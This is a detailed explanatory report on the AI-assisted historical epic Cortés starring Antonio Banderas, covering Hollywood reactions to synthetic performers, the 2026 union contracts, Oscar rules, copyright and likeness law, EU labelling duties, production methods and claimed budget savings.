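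Emily Blunt learned about the character Tilly Norwood during an interview and begged the agencies to stop. SAG-AFTRA said that Norwood "is not an actor" and that a computer program had generated her after training on the work of "countless professional performers" without permission or pay. It also objected that she had no life experience or emotion to draw on, and reminded producers that their contract required them to notify the union before using a synthetic performer.

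These are separate objections. A company could pay every actor in its training footage and still produce a character with no life experience. SAG-AFTRA's claim about unpaid training is plausible, because developers have trained many video models on unlicensed material, but it is hard to confirm for this character. IBM reported that Particle6 had not disclosed the tools it was using for *Misaligned*, the feature film announced for her in July 2026.

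Van der Velden responded to the criticism in 2025 by saying that Tilly was a piece of art, not a replacement for a human being, and compared Tilly to animation and puppetry. The comparison is partly fair, since people do not accuse cartoon characters of taking actors' jobs. But a cartoon character usually has a voice actor and does not look like someone a casting director might have hired instead. Talk of agency representation also weakened the comparison, because agents do not usually represent puppets.

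Jake Kanter, a journalist at Deadline, called the character "a fantastic bit of marketing and not much else", though he thought it important that the industry had responded. The marketing has made use of the backlash, which the character sang about in a music video in March 2026.

*Misaligned* makes the objection about jobs more concrete because it is a feature film with Tilly Norwood in the lead, a part that a human could play. In 2025, when the character had a comedy sketch and a social media following, it was easy to say that no actress had lost a part to her. Van der Velden could answer that nobody would have made this film with an unknown actress, which may well be true, since the character is the selling point. That defence would fail if other producers began to cast synthetic performers in ordinary roles. Less is known about actors' reactions to the film than about their reactions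 to the character.

### The Creators Coalition on AI

The most organised response came from people who mostly want rules rather than a ban. Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, started the Creators Coalition on AI with the producer Jonathan Wang, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and others. They announced it in December 2025. In HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Gordon-Levitt said it would include the skilled people who work alongside artists, as well as podcasters and YouTubers.

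The founders had meant to wait longer. In a later conversation with Kwan, also published by HitRecord, Gordon-Levitt said that something had "merited a response". He was most likely referring to Disney's agreement with OpenAI that month. The founders had already spent more than six months talking to unions, studios and agencies, according to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*.

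Natalie Portman, Cate Blanchett, Paul McCartney and Mark Ruffalo were among the first supporters named in The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules*. The coalition does not oppose AI outright. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) listed its four priorities:

- openness, consent and payment when companies use people's work or data
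- protection for jobs and help for workers whose jobs change
- safeguards against deepfakes and other misuse
- human authorship of creative work

The first demand would affect nearly every AI studio. Utopai, for instance, would have to account for MiniMax's training footage as well as its own. The demand to protect jobs is the hardest to reconcile with the business. AI appeals to producers largely because films need fewer working days, so a studio that kept all the old jobs would lose much of the saving. Retraining is easier to promise, but it helps set builders only if they can find work afterward.

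The coalition also has less power than a union because it cannot call a strike or negotiate a contract. Particle News' *Creators Unveil Cross-Industry Coalition to Set Rules for Generative AI in Entertainment*, an automated summary, reported that the coalition had more than 500 signatories and wanted companies to adopt voluntary standards, with lawsuits and legislation as other options. Famous supporters can embarrass a studio, and a director in demand can refuse to work with one, but those who gain most from breaking a voluntary standard are the most likely to ignore it.

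Another group has tried to involve AI companies from the start. The producer Kathleen Kennedy, who used to run Lucasfilm, privately gathered Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. In August 2026 they published a framework supporting AI under human control, Rushfield (2026) reported in *First Look*. Rushfield took part in the talks, so the report is not a detached account. Almost any AI company, including Utopai, can accept the principle of human control, so the framework's value depends on who must have control and over what. A director who approves a generated face in some sense controls the film, but an actor might reasonably want more than the director's approval.

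### People who refuse generative AI

Some film-makers reject generative AI under any conditions. Guillermo del Toro, who directed *Frankenstein* for Netflix, said in October 2025 that he would "rather die" than use it, according to Fortune (2026). He told the American broadcaster NPR that he hoped to remain uninterested in it for the rest of his life. He also compared Victor Frankenstein's arrogance to that of some people in the technology industry, who create something without considering the consequences.

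Nicolas Cage told the audience at the Saturn Awards in February 2025 that he was "a big believer in not letting robots dream for us". He argued that robots cannot reflect the human condition, and warned young actors that studios could change their performances after the shoot. His warning applies to hybrid productions as well as films with artificial actors.

The writer and director Vince Gilligan put a line in the credits of his 2025 series *Pluribus* to tell viewers that humans had made it. He has called AI "the world's most expensive and energy-intensive plagiarism machine". The actor and film-maker Justine Bateman, who rejected generative AI during the 2023 strikes, launched Credo 23, a festival for films made without it, in Los Angeles in March 2025.

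Established film-makers can refuse AI much more easily than others can. Del Toro and Gilligan can choose their projects, and a company that wants them will probably accept their terms. A junior effects artist who turns down AI work may lose the job to someone who doesn't. Still, when established film-makers refuse, they keep at least some productions open to people who work without AI, and viewers who care about the difference can find such films through a festival or a line in the credits.

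Del Toro refuses to use AI himself but supports the Creators Coalition, which accepts that other film-makers will use it.

### People on both sides

Lyonne is the clearest example of someone in both groups. In March 2025, a month before Asteria announced *Uncanny Valley*, she and more than 400 other artists signed a letter to ask for stronger protection against the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Particle News also lists her among the coalition's early leaders.

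Lyonne explained her position at a Fortune conference that December (Gerut, 2025, *Actress Natasha Lyonne dropped out of NYU and watched movies instead*). She asked why AI companies were trying to replace screenwriters when they could be working on plastic pollution. "It's about cutting costs," she said. She also criticised companies that take films without paying the casts, crews and drivers who made them possible. She wanted more people to have a say in how the industry used AI, but was not interested in "raging against the machine".

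Her objection is therefore to unpaid training and to executives who use AI to get rid of people, which is consistent with directing a film that uses a licensed model. Her position is weaker on costs. Part of the appeal of *Uncanny Valley*, its makers say, is that AI may let them tell ambitious stories on smaller budgets, but smaller budgets can also mean smaller crews.

Affleck may be on both sides too. Particle News lists him among the coalition's signatories, but its list is automated and therefore weak evidence, and The Decoder's shorter list does not include him. If he did sign, selling InterPositive three months later would not necessarily contradict his support for the coalition. A tool trained on footage shot for the purpose fits the coalition's demand for consent well, though its demand for job protection would be harder for him to meet.

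James Cameron supports using AI in filmmaking but objects to generating performances with it. He joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image and video models, in 2024, and TheWrap reported his excitement about a "new wave" of storytelling. But in a television interview in November 2025, he called the idea of generating an actor and a performance from a text prompt "horrifying". Cameron has spent years using performance capture to turn actors into blue aliens, so he does not object to changing how an actor looks, as long as a person gave the performance. By that standard, *Cortés* would be acceptable if the software leaves Banderas's acting alone, but *Misaligned* would not.

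Gordon-Levitt's position is closer to Lyonne's than to del Toro's because he, like her, wants rules and payment. In August, TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI (*Joseph Gordon-Levitt*, 2026), a year after Lyonne appeared on the list.

### Reactions to Banderas

No union, film-maker or historian seems to have responded publicly to Banderas's casting by early December 2026. Much of the coverage, including the articles in Diario de Cultura and El Financiero, was about the companies' announcement, so a remark on social media or in a smaller outlet could easily have gone unnoticed.

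SAG-AFTRA has continued to argue that copying an actor's image or voice requires the actor's consent, as Montañez Romero (2026) reported in November in *La IA divide a Hollywood*. Nothing known about *Cortés* conflicts with that position. Historians have little to judge until they see how the film presents Marina, Moctezuma and the destruction of the city.

The silence contrasts sharply with the reception of Tilly Norwood, whom actors and their union condemned within days, but it is not evidence of approval. The most likely explanation is that other actors worry much less about a famous actor taking a part in person than about a character who could take parts from them.

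## Contracts, award rules and laws in force in 2026

Two American companies are making *Cortés* with a Spanish star, a French director and a production base in Paris, so no single set of rules covers the film. Variety India's *Utopai Is Revolutionizing Storytelling*, a sponsored article published before the shoot, announced a "Paris-based production" that would film in Spain in September. In October, Libertad Digital's *Antonio Banderas dará vida a Hernán Cortés en un filme épico* (2026) gave Paris as the filming location. The newspaper may have taken "Paris-based" to mean that the crew filmed there, or the film may have been shot in both countries. French and Spanish law could therefore both matter, alongside EU law, American copyright law and the American union contracts.

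### The 2026 union contracts

The Writers Guild settled first, and a key aim in its talks was to rescue its health fund. According to the WGA's summary of the deal, the new contract keeps all the AI protections of 2023 and adds one requirement, that a company notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts, or the films made from them, to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it apparently gained neither the power to block a licence nor a minimum payment. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). It runs until 1 May 2030.

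The actors' contract changed much more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), prepared before the vote, lists a dozen AI terms, six of which are relevant to a film like *Cortés*.

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not spelled out | Same consent and pay rules as a scanned replica |
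| Altering a performance without new consent | Allowed if the scene stays substantially as scripted or performed | Same, but only a script the actor had by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| Replica that the producer did not make | Consent needed, pay negotiable | Consent, at least the daily minimum, and residuals |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
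| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notify the union and bargain | Also show "significant additional value"; the union can seek damages |
| Licensing performances to train AI | Regular meetings with the union | Written notice, and talks on request |

The rule on replicas made without a scan is probably the most important for an AI studio. In 2023 the usual worry was that actors would be scanned by a ring of cameras. A company can now build a replica from the footage it shot for the film, and the makers of *Cortés* will have plenty of footage of Banderas.

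The change to "scripted" stops a producer from rewriting a scene after the shoot and then altering the performance to match. But the producer can probably still add tears that an actress left out, if the script she received called for them.

Under other terms, producers must limit access to an actor's replica, and if they sell it, they stay responsible for the actor's rights unless the union approves the buyer. They also need a business reason to ask for a scan, though they do not have to volunteer it. These rules would matter if a company treated a good actor as an AI asset to reuse in other projects, an idea that came up in the July interview with Cecilia Shen.

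Many people had expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly tax", named after Tilly Norwood, on the use of synthetic performers. A producer who used one would have paid into a fund what a union actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was unacceptable because their use of such characters was still hypothetical. The union got the "significant additional value" test instead. A producer has to show that a synthetic performer adds such value over both a live actor and a digital replica. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, for example, the union can ask why the producer doesn't use a replica of a union actor, who could refuse or ask for money.

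Nobody defined "significant additional value". RedShark News reported that union leaders expect the test and the threat of arbitration to confine synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks a dispute would take about a month, which a producer would have to build into the schedule. That delay should deter a studio that has booked a soundstage and a crew more than an AI studio, which can generate the character a month later at little extra cost. The definition of a synthetic performer still leaves out characters with a human voice, a gap critics pointed out in 2023.

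The most likely dispute over *Cortés* would be about crowds. A generated priest who confronts Cortés fills a role that a person could play, but it is less clear whether ten thousand generated warriors on a distant shore fill ten thousand roles, one or none. The producers could argue that nobody would have hired that many extras.

The training clause applies when a producer licenses performances, for payment, to an unaffiliated company that trains a publicly available AI system. It therefore fits companies like Disney better than companies like Utopai, which are both producers and AI developers. If Utopai used its own footage of Banderas to improve PAI, it would not be licensing anything to an outside company, so, going by the agents' wording, it would not have to notify the union. Utopai has not announced any such plan, and an actor with Banderas's bargaining power could forbid such use in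 his own contract.

Of the actors who voted, 91.42 per cent approved the deal, but turnout was 19.25 per cent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 18 per cent of eligible members therefore voted yes, compared with about 30 per cent in 2023. Low turnout could reflect satisfaction or resignation. The contract runs until 30 June 2030. Unions normally give up the right to strike during a contract, so actors will have little leverage over AI until then, however much video models improve.

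### When the contract follows an actor abroad

The American union contract can still cover an actor who films in Spain. According to SAG-AFTRA's *What is Global Rule One?*, members may not work anywhere in the world for an employer who has not signed with the union if the union has a national contract for that kind of work, as it does for feature films. Until May 2002 the union enforced the rule only on productions shot in the United States, but it now also applies the rule to members who work abroad for foreign producers, according to another SAG-AFTRA notice. Penalties range from a reprimand to expulsion.

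The rule binds the actor rather than the film, so if a producer has not signed the union's contract, the union can punish its member but cannot enforce the AI terms against the producer. If the producer has signed, the contract includes the consent and replica rules. Banderas has made American films for more than thirty years and is very likely a member. Spanish and French actors in smaller parts may not be, in which case their protection would depend on local law and whatever terms they negotiated themselves.

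Neither company has announced whether *Cortés* has a SAG-AFTRA contract. The closest statement is in a Variety India article, which reports that production of another project, the series *Space Nation*, should take place "in alignment with Hollywood guilds". The article does not say this about *Cortés*. Even for *Space Nation*, the phrase is weak evidence of a contract, because it comes from sponsored material and could mean following the rules without signing anything a union can enforce.

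Banderas's participation is the best indirect evidence that *Cortés* is covered, since a union member in his position would have little reason to risk a penalty for one film. The same reasoning applies to Nicholas Kazan, because the Writers Guild also forbids its members to work for companies that have not signed its contract. Kazan wrote the original script long before Utopai existed, so the 2026 terms would matter to him mainly for rewrites.

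### What the Oscars require

In 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, stated in its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". The rules left voters to judge how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship".

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences tightened its rules on AI on 1 May 2026. Under its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), an acting nomination requires a credited role "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must be "human-authored". The Academy can also ask for more information about how a film used generative AI and who created what. Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) called the change a blow for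 Tilly Norwood. Two months earlier, an Instagram post in Tilly Norwood's name had said the character was looking forward to going to the Oscars.

These rules cover films released in 2026. *Cortés* is due in 2027, so it would compete under the next set. The Academy will probably publish those rules in spring 2027 and could tighten them again.

If the rules stay as they are, Kazan's screenplay should qualify most easily. A version of it was in the trade press in 2006, sixteen years before ChatGPT, and only later revisions made with AI could raise doubts. Banderas should qualify too if he performed the whole part on camera, but the word "demonstrably" in the rules means the producers may need to prove it. They would be wise to keep the original footage of every scene in case the Academy asks how much of the performance is his. Adrien Brody won for *The Brutalist* under the earlier rules, and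 the new wording does not clearly exclude small corrections like those made to his Hungarian vowels.

The announcement has no human-only rule for visual effects or production design, the categories in which an AI-generated Tenochtitlan would be most visible. The Academy can ask questions about the use of AI in those categories, and voters make the decision.

### Who can own an AI-made image

American copyright protects only what a human has created. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, ruling against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. Thaler's case was extreme, and film-makers face the harder question of how much a person has to contribute for a work to be protected.

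The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that writing prompts does not, with the technology then available, make someone the author of the result, even after many attempts, because the user does not control how the system turns the words into a picture. But people can hold copyright in what they add, such as a drawing that remains visible in the generated image, later changes by hand, or the selection and arrangement of several images. The office had already made this distinction in 2023 for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, when it protected the text and the arrangement of the pages but not the individual pictures, which the author had made with the image generator Midjourney.

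A film with some generated images is therefore still protected as a film. Anyone who put a pirated copy of *Cortés* online would be copying its script, camerawork, editing and music. Protection is weakest for images that a model made on its own. A competitor could perhaps use a wholly generated view of Tenochtitlan as the background of a video game. That would be awkward for a company that wants to own its films partly so that it can make sequels.

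Cybever's previz-to-video method helps with copyright because an artist who decided where the causeway runs and how high the temple stands can point to those choices in the finished shot. The stone texture that the model added would remain unprotected. Hand-drawn storyboards and dated versions of a design are also useful evidence of an artist's choices. Producers need such records anyway, because applicants for registration must tell the Copyright Office about any AI-generated material that is more than trivial.

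EU copyright law is unlikely to offer more protection. It requires a work to be the author's "own intellectual creation", a standard that a picture generated from a short prompt would probably not meet.

### The lawsuits over training

The lawsuit closest to Utopai is the one that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. brought against MiniMax, whose H3 model is the basis of Utopai X. The studios accuse MiniMax of using their films to train its video service, Hailuo AI, and of letting customers generate their characters. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026) noted that the judge's opinion included one of the studios' examples, involving the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO.

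On 22 May 2026, a federal judge in California refused a request by MiniMax and a related company in Singapore to dismiss the case. The companies had disputed the court's jurisdiction over them. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reported that the Chinese company's trademark filings in the United States gave the court enough of a connection. The judge also found it plausible that MiniMax had infringed copyright both in training and by producing "near perfect likenesses" of the characters, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported that the claims cover both MiniMax's own copying and its responsibility for copying by others.

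At this stage a judge decides only whether the studios would have a case if their allegations were true, so the ruling does not mean that MiniMax broke the law. MiniMax can still dispute the facts or argue fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

The risk to Utopai is indirect. MiniMax released H3 two months after the ruling, so the original complaint cannot have been about that model, though the studios could try to add it. If they won, MiniMax might have to pay damages or restrict its models, but it is unclear how such an order would affect a company that had already downloaded H3 and trained it further. Utopai would face a more direct risk if its own films showed somebody else's characters, which is unlikely in a story set in 1519. It is also not known whether *Cortés* is being made with Utopai X.

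Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are also suing Midjourney, in a case that may reveal more about what goes into these models. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for giving the studios access to Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the pictures and video used for its video model and for versions 4 to 8 of its image models into online storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person. This is a large concession, because outsiders have mostly had to guess what video models were trained on, though the public will not see the material.

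Midjourney is trying to remove from the case the claim that it is liable for what its users generate. It relies on a Supreme Court decision of March 2026 that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. The studios reply that the decision does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. As of mid-October, the judge had not ruled.

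YouTube creators have also sued. One suit accuses ByteDance, TikTok's owner, of getting around YouTube's technical barriers to take millions of videos and train its video models on them. A judge in California let the case proceed, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Runway failed to get a similar case in New York dismissed, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. A company might therefore lose over how it obtained the videos even if courts later accept training itself as fair use.

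None of these rulings decides whether training a video model on films is legal. A producer who wants to avoid the question can use a model trained on licensed footage, such as Marey.

### Rights over a face and a voice

In the United States, state laws provide most of the protection against unwanted replicas. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers only intimate images. A broader bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give people a national right over replicas of their voice and likeness. Members of Congress reintroduced it in April 2025, but it does not appear to have passed.

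California's law on replica contracts, which took effect in January 2025, makes a clause unenforceable if it lets a replica do work that the actor would have done in person, it does not describe the use reasonably specifically, and the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating the terms. The law could help a beginner who signed alone, but probably not Banderas, who presumably has lawyers. A separate California law requires permission from the heirs for replicas of performers who died within the past 70 years, the kind of permission at issue with Val Kilmer's replica.

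Cases over a mere resemblance are harder to win. The Indigenous actress Q'orianka Kilcher accused Disney and James Cameron of using her face to design the main character of *Avatar*. A federal judge dismissed her suit but allowed her to amend it, according to Law360's *Disney, Cameron Beat Actress' 'Avatar' Likeness Suit, For Now*. A video model could cause a similar dispute without anyone intending it. If a generated noblewoman at Moctezuma's court looked like a real actress, the actress might suspect that the model was trained on her films, and the producers might not know whether it was.

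A 1982 Spanish law on honour, privacy and image requires a person's express consent to the use of their image, and lets them withdraw it at any time if they compensate the other side. In January 2026 the Spanish government approved a draft that would update the law to deal with AI imitations of people's faces and voices.

Spain's intellectual property law also requires an actor's express permission, during the actor's lifetime, to dub a performance into the actor's own language. If Banderas plays Cortés in English, the producers would need his agreement to dub the film into Spanish wherever that law applies, whether another actor or a copy of his voice speaks the lines. The new SAG-AFTRA rule on dubbing would not help him, because the film began shooting in September 2026, most of a year too early for the rule to apply.

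In France, producers need an actor's written authorisation to record and use a performance. Actors also have a right to respect for their performance, and they cannot sell that right. Since 2024, it has been a crime to publish an AI-generated image or recording of a person without consent unless it is obviously artificial or labelled as such. An ordinary contract with Banderas should give the consent these rules require, provided it covers what the software does with his likeness.

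### The EU's labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, so it will be in force when *Cortés* comes out. Companies that supply AI systems must mark generated pictures, sound and video in a form that other software can detect, and companies that use the systems have a separate duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market, but it did not propose postponing the users' duty.

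Under the EU's AI Act, a user who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. It also covers companies outside the EU, including American producers, when people in the EU use what their systems produce.

The duty is lighter for films. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or fictional work, its makers only have to disclose that such material exists, in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. A line in the credits would probably be enough.

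It is debatable how much of *Cortés* would meet the definition. Tenochtitlan no longer exists, and no sensible viewer would mistake images of it in 1519 for real footage. A generated or heavily altered shot of Banderas, a real person, comes much closer. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, with the lower amount applying to small companies. For a company with less than $50 million in revenue, as Forbes estimated for Utopai in 2025, that would be under $1.5 million. A line in the credits costs almost nothing, so the producers have little reason to risk a dispute over the definition.

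This will do little to relieve the unease that Banderas expressed in September. Viewers would learn, perhaps after two hours, that the film contains AI images, but they would not learn which images were AI.

### Public money for a film with less to build

Neither Utopai nor Ex Machina appears to have mentioned public funding for *Cortés*. They could still be eligible for tax incentives, which reward productions for spending money locally. Spain's national scheme returns 30 per cent of the first million euros that a foreign production spends there and 25 per cent of the rest, up to a limit. France refunds 30 per cent of eligible spending, or 40 per cent if the production spends more than €2 million on visual effects in the country. France also requires the film to pass a points test on its links to French or European culture.

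AI reduces the value of these schemes because it reduces the spending they reward. Suppose a conventional film would spend €10 million in Spain. It would get back €2.55 million and pay €7.45 million. If generated sets and crowds cut the Spanish spending to €4 million, the refund would fall to €1.05 million and the net cost to €2.95 million. The producer would save €4.5 million, not €6 million, before paying for the AI work. Those payments would earn nothing from Spain if they went to a company in California. (The amounts are invented, but the percentages are the real ones.)

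Direct grants would be harder to get. Spain's film institute gives its production grants to films with official Spanish nationality, which normally requires a Spanish producer and a mostly Spanish or European team. Two American companies would need a Spanish co-producer.

### One close-up of Banderas

Suppose the crew films Banderas for ten seconds on a stage in Spain. In the script he has read, Cortés speaks to his captains with Tenochtitlan behind him. The software later adds the city at dusk behind Banderas and warms the light on his face.

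Banderas has to consent to the filming and to the use of the footage, and his contract will cover both. If the SAG-AFTRA terms apply, the new background and warmer light should need no further consent, because the scene remains as he read and performed it. The producers would need his consent again to have the software generate a new line for Cortés, because that would use a digital replica of him, even though nobody ever scanned him.

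The difficult case between these two arises when a video model redraws the whole frame, including the face, even though the director asked only for a city. The producers can call the result an alteration if the mouth and eyes still move exactly as Banderas moved them, but he could argue that it is no longer his performance if the model has softened his expression. An effects artist can avoid the problem by putting the filmed face back over the generated picture.

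The designers don't need anyone's consent to depict Tenochtitlan, but they would need a living artist's permission to copy that artist's reconstruction of it.

Under EU law, the software supplier must ensure that the generated material carries a machine-readable mark. The producers should add a disclosure to the credits if the software changed Banderas noticeably, and it would be sensible to add one even if it did not. US federal law imposes no general duty to label AI images in feature films, but the Academy could ask about the shot if Banderas were being considered for an award.

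The producers can fully own the filmed performance because people lit, framed and shot it. Their rights in the background depend on how they made it. If an artist placed the causeway and towers in a 3D model, those choices are protected to the extent that they remain visible. If someone typed "Tenochtitlan at dusk" and picked one of the results, a rival could probably cut Banderas out of the frame and legally reuse the background.

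## How Cortés is being made and what it may cost

Alex Proyas, the Australian director of *The Crow*, *Dark City* and *I, Robot*, took over *Cortés* in November 2026, a few weeks into production. The producers gave no reason for replacing Paul Mignot, who had been named in the announcement a month earlier. Piwoński's *Reżyser kultowego filmu science fiction, często porównywanego do Matrixa, wraca* (2026), a Polish report, says Mignot left the project, but GeekTyrant's *Alex Proyas Takes Over Directing AI-Enabled Historical Epic CORTÉS Starring Antonio Banderas* quotes the production as confirming that he "remains attached to the project in another capacity". The direct quotation is the better evidence, though it doesn't specify his current role.

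Reports conflict on when filming began. In late summer the plan was to shoot in Spain in September. On 12 October The News International wrote that it was unclear when filming would start. A day later Libertad Digital placed the production in studios in Paris, and Diario de Cultura then reported that it was under way in Paris, with additional filming in Spain. In November GeekTyrant wrote that production had begun in both places "a few weeks ago".

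A start in September or early October would fit most of this, and The News International's reporter may not have had the date. The word "production" may have added to the confusion, because at an AI studio it can include building a digital city. The companies could therefore have truthfully described *Cortés* as in production in Paris before any actor arrived. No report up to early December says that filming has finished.

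The 2027 release is also less firm than it looked in October, because Utopai Studios' own page for the film leaves the date open. The studio may only be cautious, but a new director in the middle of a shoot is a common reason for delay, and Proyas has another film, *Heaven*, due in 2027.

### Four directors, and one film or two

Proyas is the fourth director the companies or their sales agent have named. Kirk Petruccelli was the director at the 2025 launch. Martin Weisz came next, according to K5 International's page, which must date from 2026 because it lists Ex Machina, founded that January, as the production company. Mignot had replaced him by late summer. Weisz may not have had time for *Cortés* because he is directing all eight episodes of *Space Nation*, which is already in production.

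Proyas already knew one of the producers. He is making *Heaven* with Marco Weber's Ex Machina, and he credited that collaboration with opening up new possibilities for *Cortés*. He should need less time than a newcomer to learn the tools. The changes he can make depend on the existing material. With a 3D model of Tenochtitlan, he can move a virtual camera cheaply. If he dislikes the way Mignot filmed Banderas, he may have to bring the actor back. It is not known how much of Mignot's footage he will keep.

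The number of films has probably changed too, from the two that Utopai Studios planned in 2025 to one. The company's current page calls *Cortés* a "theatrical feature", and The Film Catalogue lists one English-language film of 120 minutes. But a second entry there, *Utopai Studios x K5 International Promo*, which advertises an hour-long presentation at the American Film Market on 12 November 2026, describes *Cortés* as two features of 120 minutes each.

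That second entry is most likely out of date. It names Weisz as director, although the press reported Proyas's appointment the same week, and it lists placeholder letters instead of a cast, although Banderas's name had been public since July. The evidence therefore best supports a single film. The companies could still make a second if the first does well, but they have not announced one.

The original two films would have run about 200 minutes in total, so a single 120-minute film is 40 per cent shorter, which affects any comparison of costs. It may also cover less of the war. If it ends on the ridge above Tenochtitlan, as the catalogue's synopsis does, it would leave out the siege, saving a great deal of money with or without AI.

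### Filmed actors in generated places

The companies have said they will film the actors and put them in digital surroundings, but little else about their method. Piwoński noted that there was still no detailed explanation of what the AI would do. Variety India's sponsored article places *Cortés* between two other Utopai projects in its reliance on AI. AI supports a few visual elements in the drama *Half Moon* and is the main production method for the company's *Journey to the West*, while in *Cortés* it is supposed to help with scale. The article also calls PAI one of several technologies that film-makers can use alongside traditional techniques, so Utopai's software may not produce every artificial image in the film.

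With any method of this kind, a shot of Banderas walking along the causeway requires the effects team to first separate him from whatever stood behind him on the stage. A plain coloured screen makes this easier, but loose hair and the edge of a moving cloak are still difficult to separate.

The software must then calculate how the real camera moved. If the camera travelled a metre to the left, a nearby wall should slide across the picture much further than a distant temple. If the generated city moves by the wrong amount, Banderas will seem to float in front of it. The light must match too, so if a lamp is on his left, the sun over Tenochtitlan must also be on his left, at about the same height.

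Scenes with physical contact are harder. Banderas's boots should throw shadows on the stone, and if he wades ashore, the water has to move around his legs. A video model can handle all of this by redrawing the whole frame, but it may also alter his face. In a fight, he also needs a real person to hit, or at least to react to. AI is therefore much more likely to save money on a speech on a ridge than on hand-to-hand combat, which still requires stunt performers, rehearsals and safe weapons.

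The filming in Spain suggests that some of the surroundings will be real, since the crew could have filmed an actor against a blank screen in the Paris studios. Perhaps the producers wanted real sunlight, a coast or dry hills, but they have not explained the choice. Filming on location gives the software real scenery to extend, but it also brings back some of the travel and hotel costs that the method is supposed to avoid.

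The most important missing number is the share of shots that a model generates or alters. A two-hour film might have 1,500 shots. It could be called "AI-enabled" whether software supplied the background in 150 of them or changed them all, but it would need many real sets in the first case and hardly any in the second.

Little is known about the crowds or the Indigenous characters either. The announcements name no cast member except Banderas, although Proyas has described the story as "told through the eyes of the extraordinary woman" who becomes Cortés's interpreter. A human actress is almost certainly playing Marina, the interpreter, because the part is so large and nobody has suggested otherwise. Software could generate all the people in the markets and armies of Tenochtitlan, or multiply a small group of filmed extras.

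This choice could also affect the film's historical accuracy. No film of an Aztec market exists for a video model to be trained on. The model may combine later paintings, old adventure films and video games, and produce a crowd that looks convincing to most viewers but wrong to a historian. An adviser can check the costumes that filmed extras wear, but has to check generated extras in the images themselves, possibly shot by shot. The producers have not announced who, if anyone, is checking the images.

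The companies also have not disclosed which model they are using, so it is unclear what its developers trained it on. They have not published the crew's terms of hire either. These affect the budget, because a small crew on ordinary union rates costs a different amount from one that works for less in return for a share of the profits.

### Under $10 million against $250 million

The July interview article in 封面新闻 reports that 30 to 40 people can do the work on *Cortés* for less than $10 million, where traditional Hollywood would need thousands of people and $250 million. This is the article's own statement, not a quotation from Cecilia Shen. It appeared about two months before the planned start of filming and before the latest change of director, so it is a forecast at best.

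The wording is also ambiguous. In the Chinese, the small crew is supposed to deliver blockbuster-level *visual effects* (视效). The sentence could mean that the whole film costs less than $10 million and looks like one that cost $250 million, or that $10 million pays for the effects and that Banderas, the script and the shoot are extra. The mention of a film crew favours the first, bolder reading.

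On that reading, the companies would cut the budget by at least 96 per cent. Cheaper effects alone could not save that much. As a hypothetical example, if effects made up 40 per cent of the conventional budget, or $100 million, and AI made them free, the film would still cost $150 million, fifteen times the reported figure. The other $140 million of the saving would have to come from sets, extras, travel, pay and time.

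AI can reduce some of those costs, but most of the claimed saving would come from filming much less of the story in the real world. A director could have done part of that twenty years ago by filming actors in front of a screen, but AI might make the result look good enough for audiences to accept.

The size of the saving also depends on which epics *Cortés* is compared with. Nobody has published the estimate behind the $250 million, but it is a believable price for the very largest epics. StudioBinder gives the same figure for Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey*, his most expensive film, shot over six months in countries from Morocco to Iceland. Other epics cost much less. *Desert Warrior*, which Rupert Wyatt began filming in the Saudi desert in 2021, cost a reported $150 million, according to Screen Daily. Piwoński puts *Gods of Egypt*, which Proyas himself directed, at about $140 million.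 *Conquistador*, the earlier attempt to film Kazan's story, had a planned budget of $40 million in 2006, or roughly $65 million today.

| Comparison | Reported or planned budget | Cut if *Cortés* costs $10 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conventional *Cortés*, or *The Odyssey* | $250 million | 96% |
| *Desert Warrior* | $150 million | 93% |
| *Gods of Egypt* | $140 million | 93% |
| *Conquistador*, adjusted for inflation | about $65 million | 85% |

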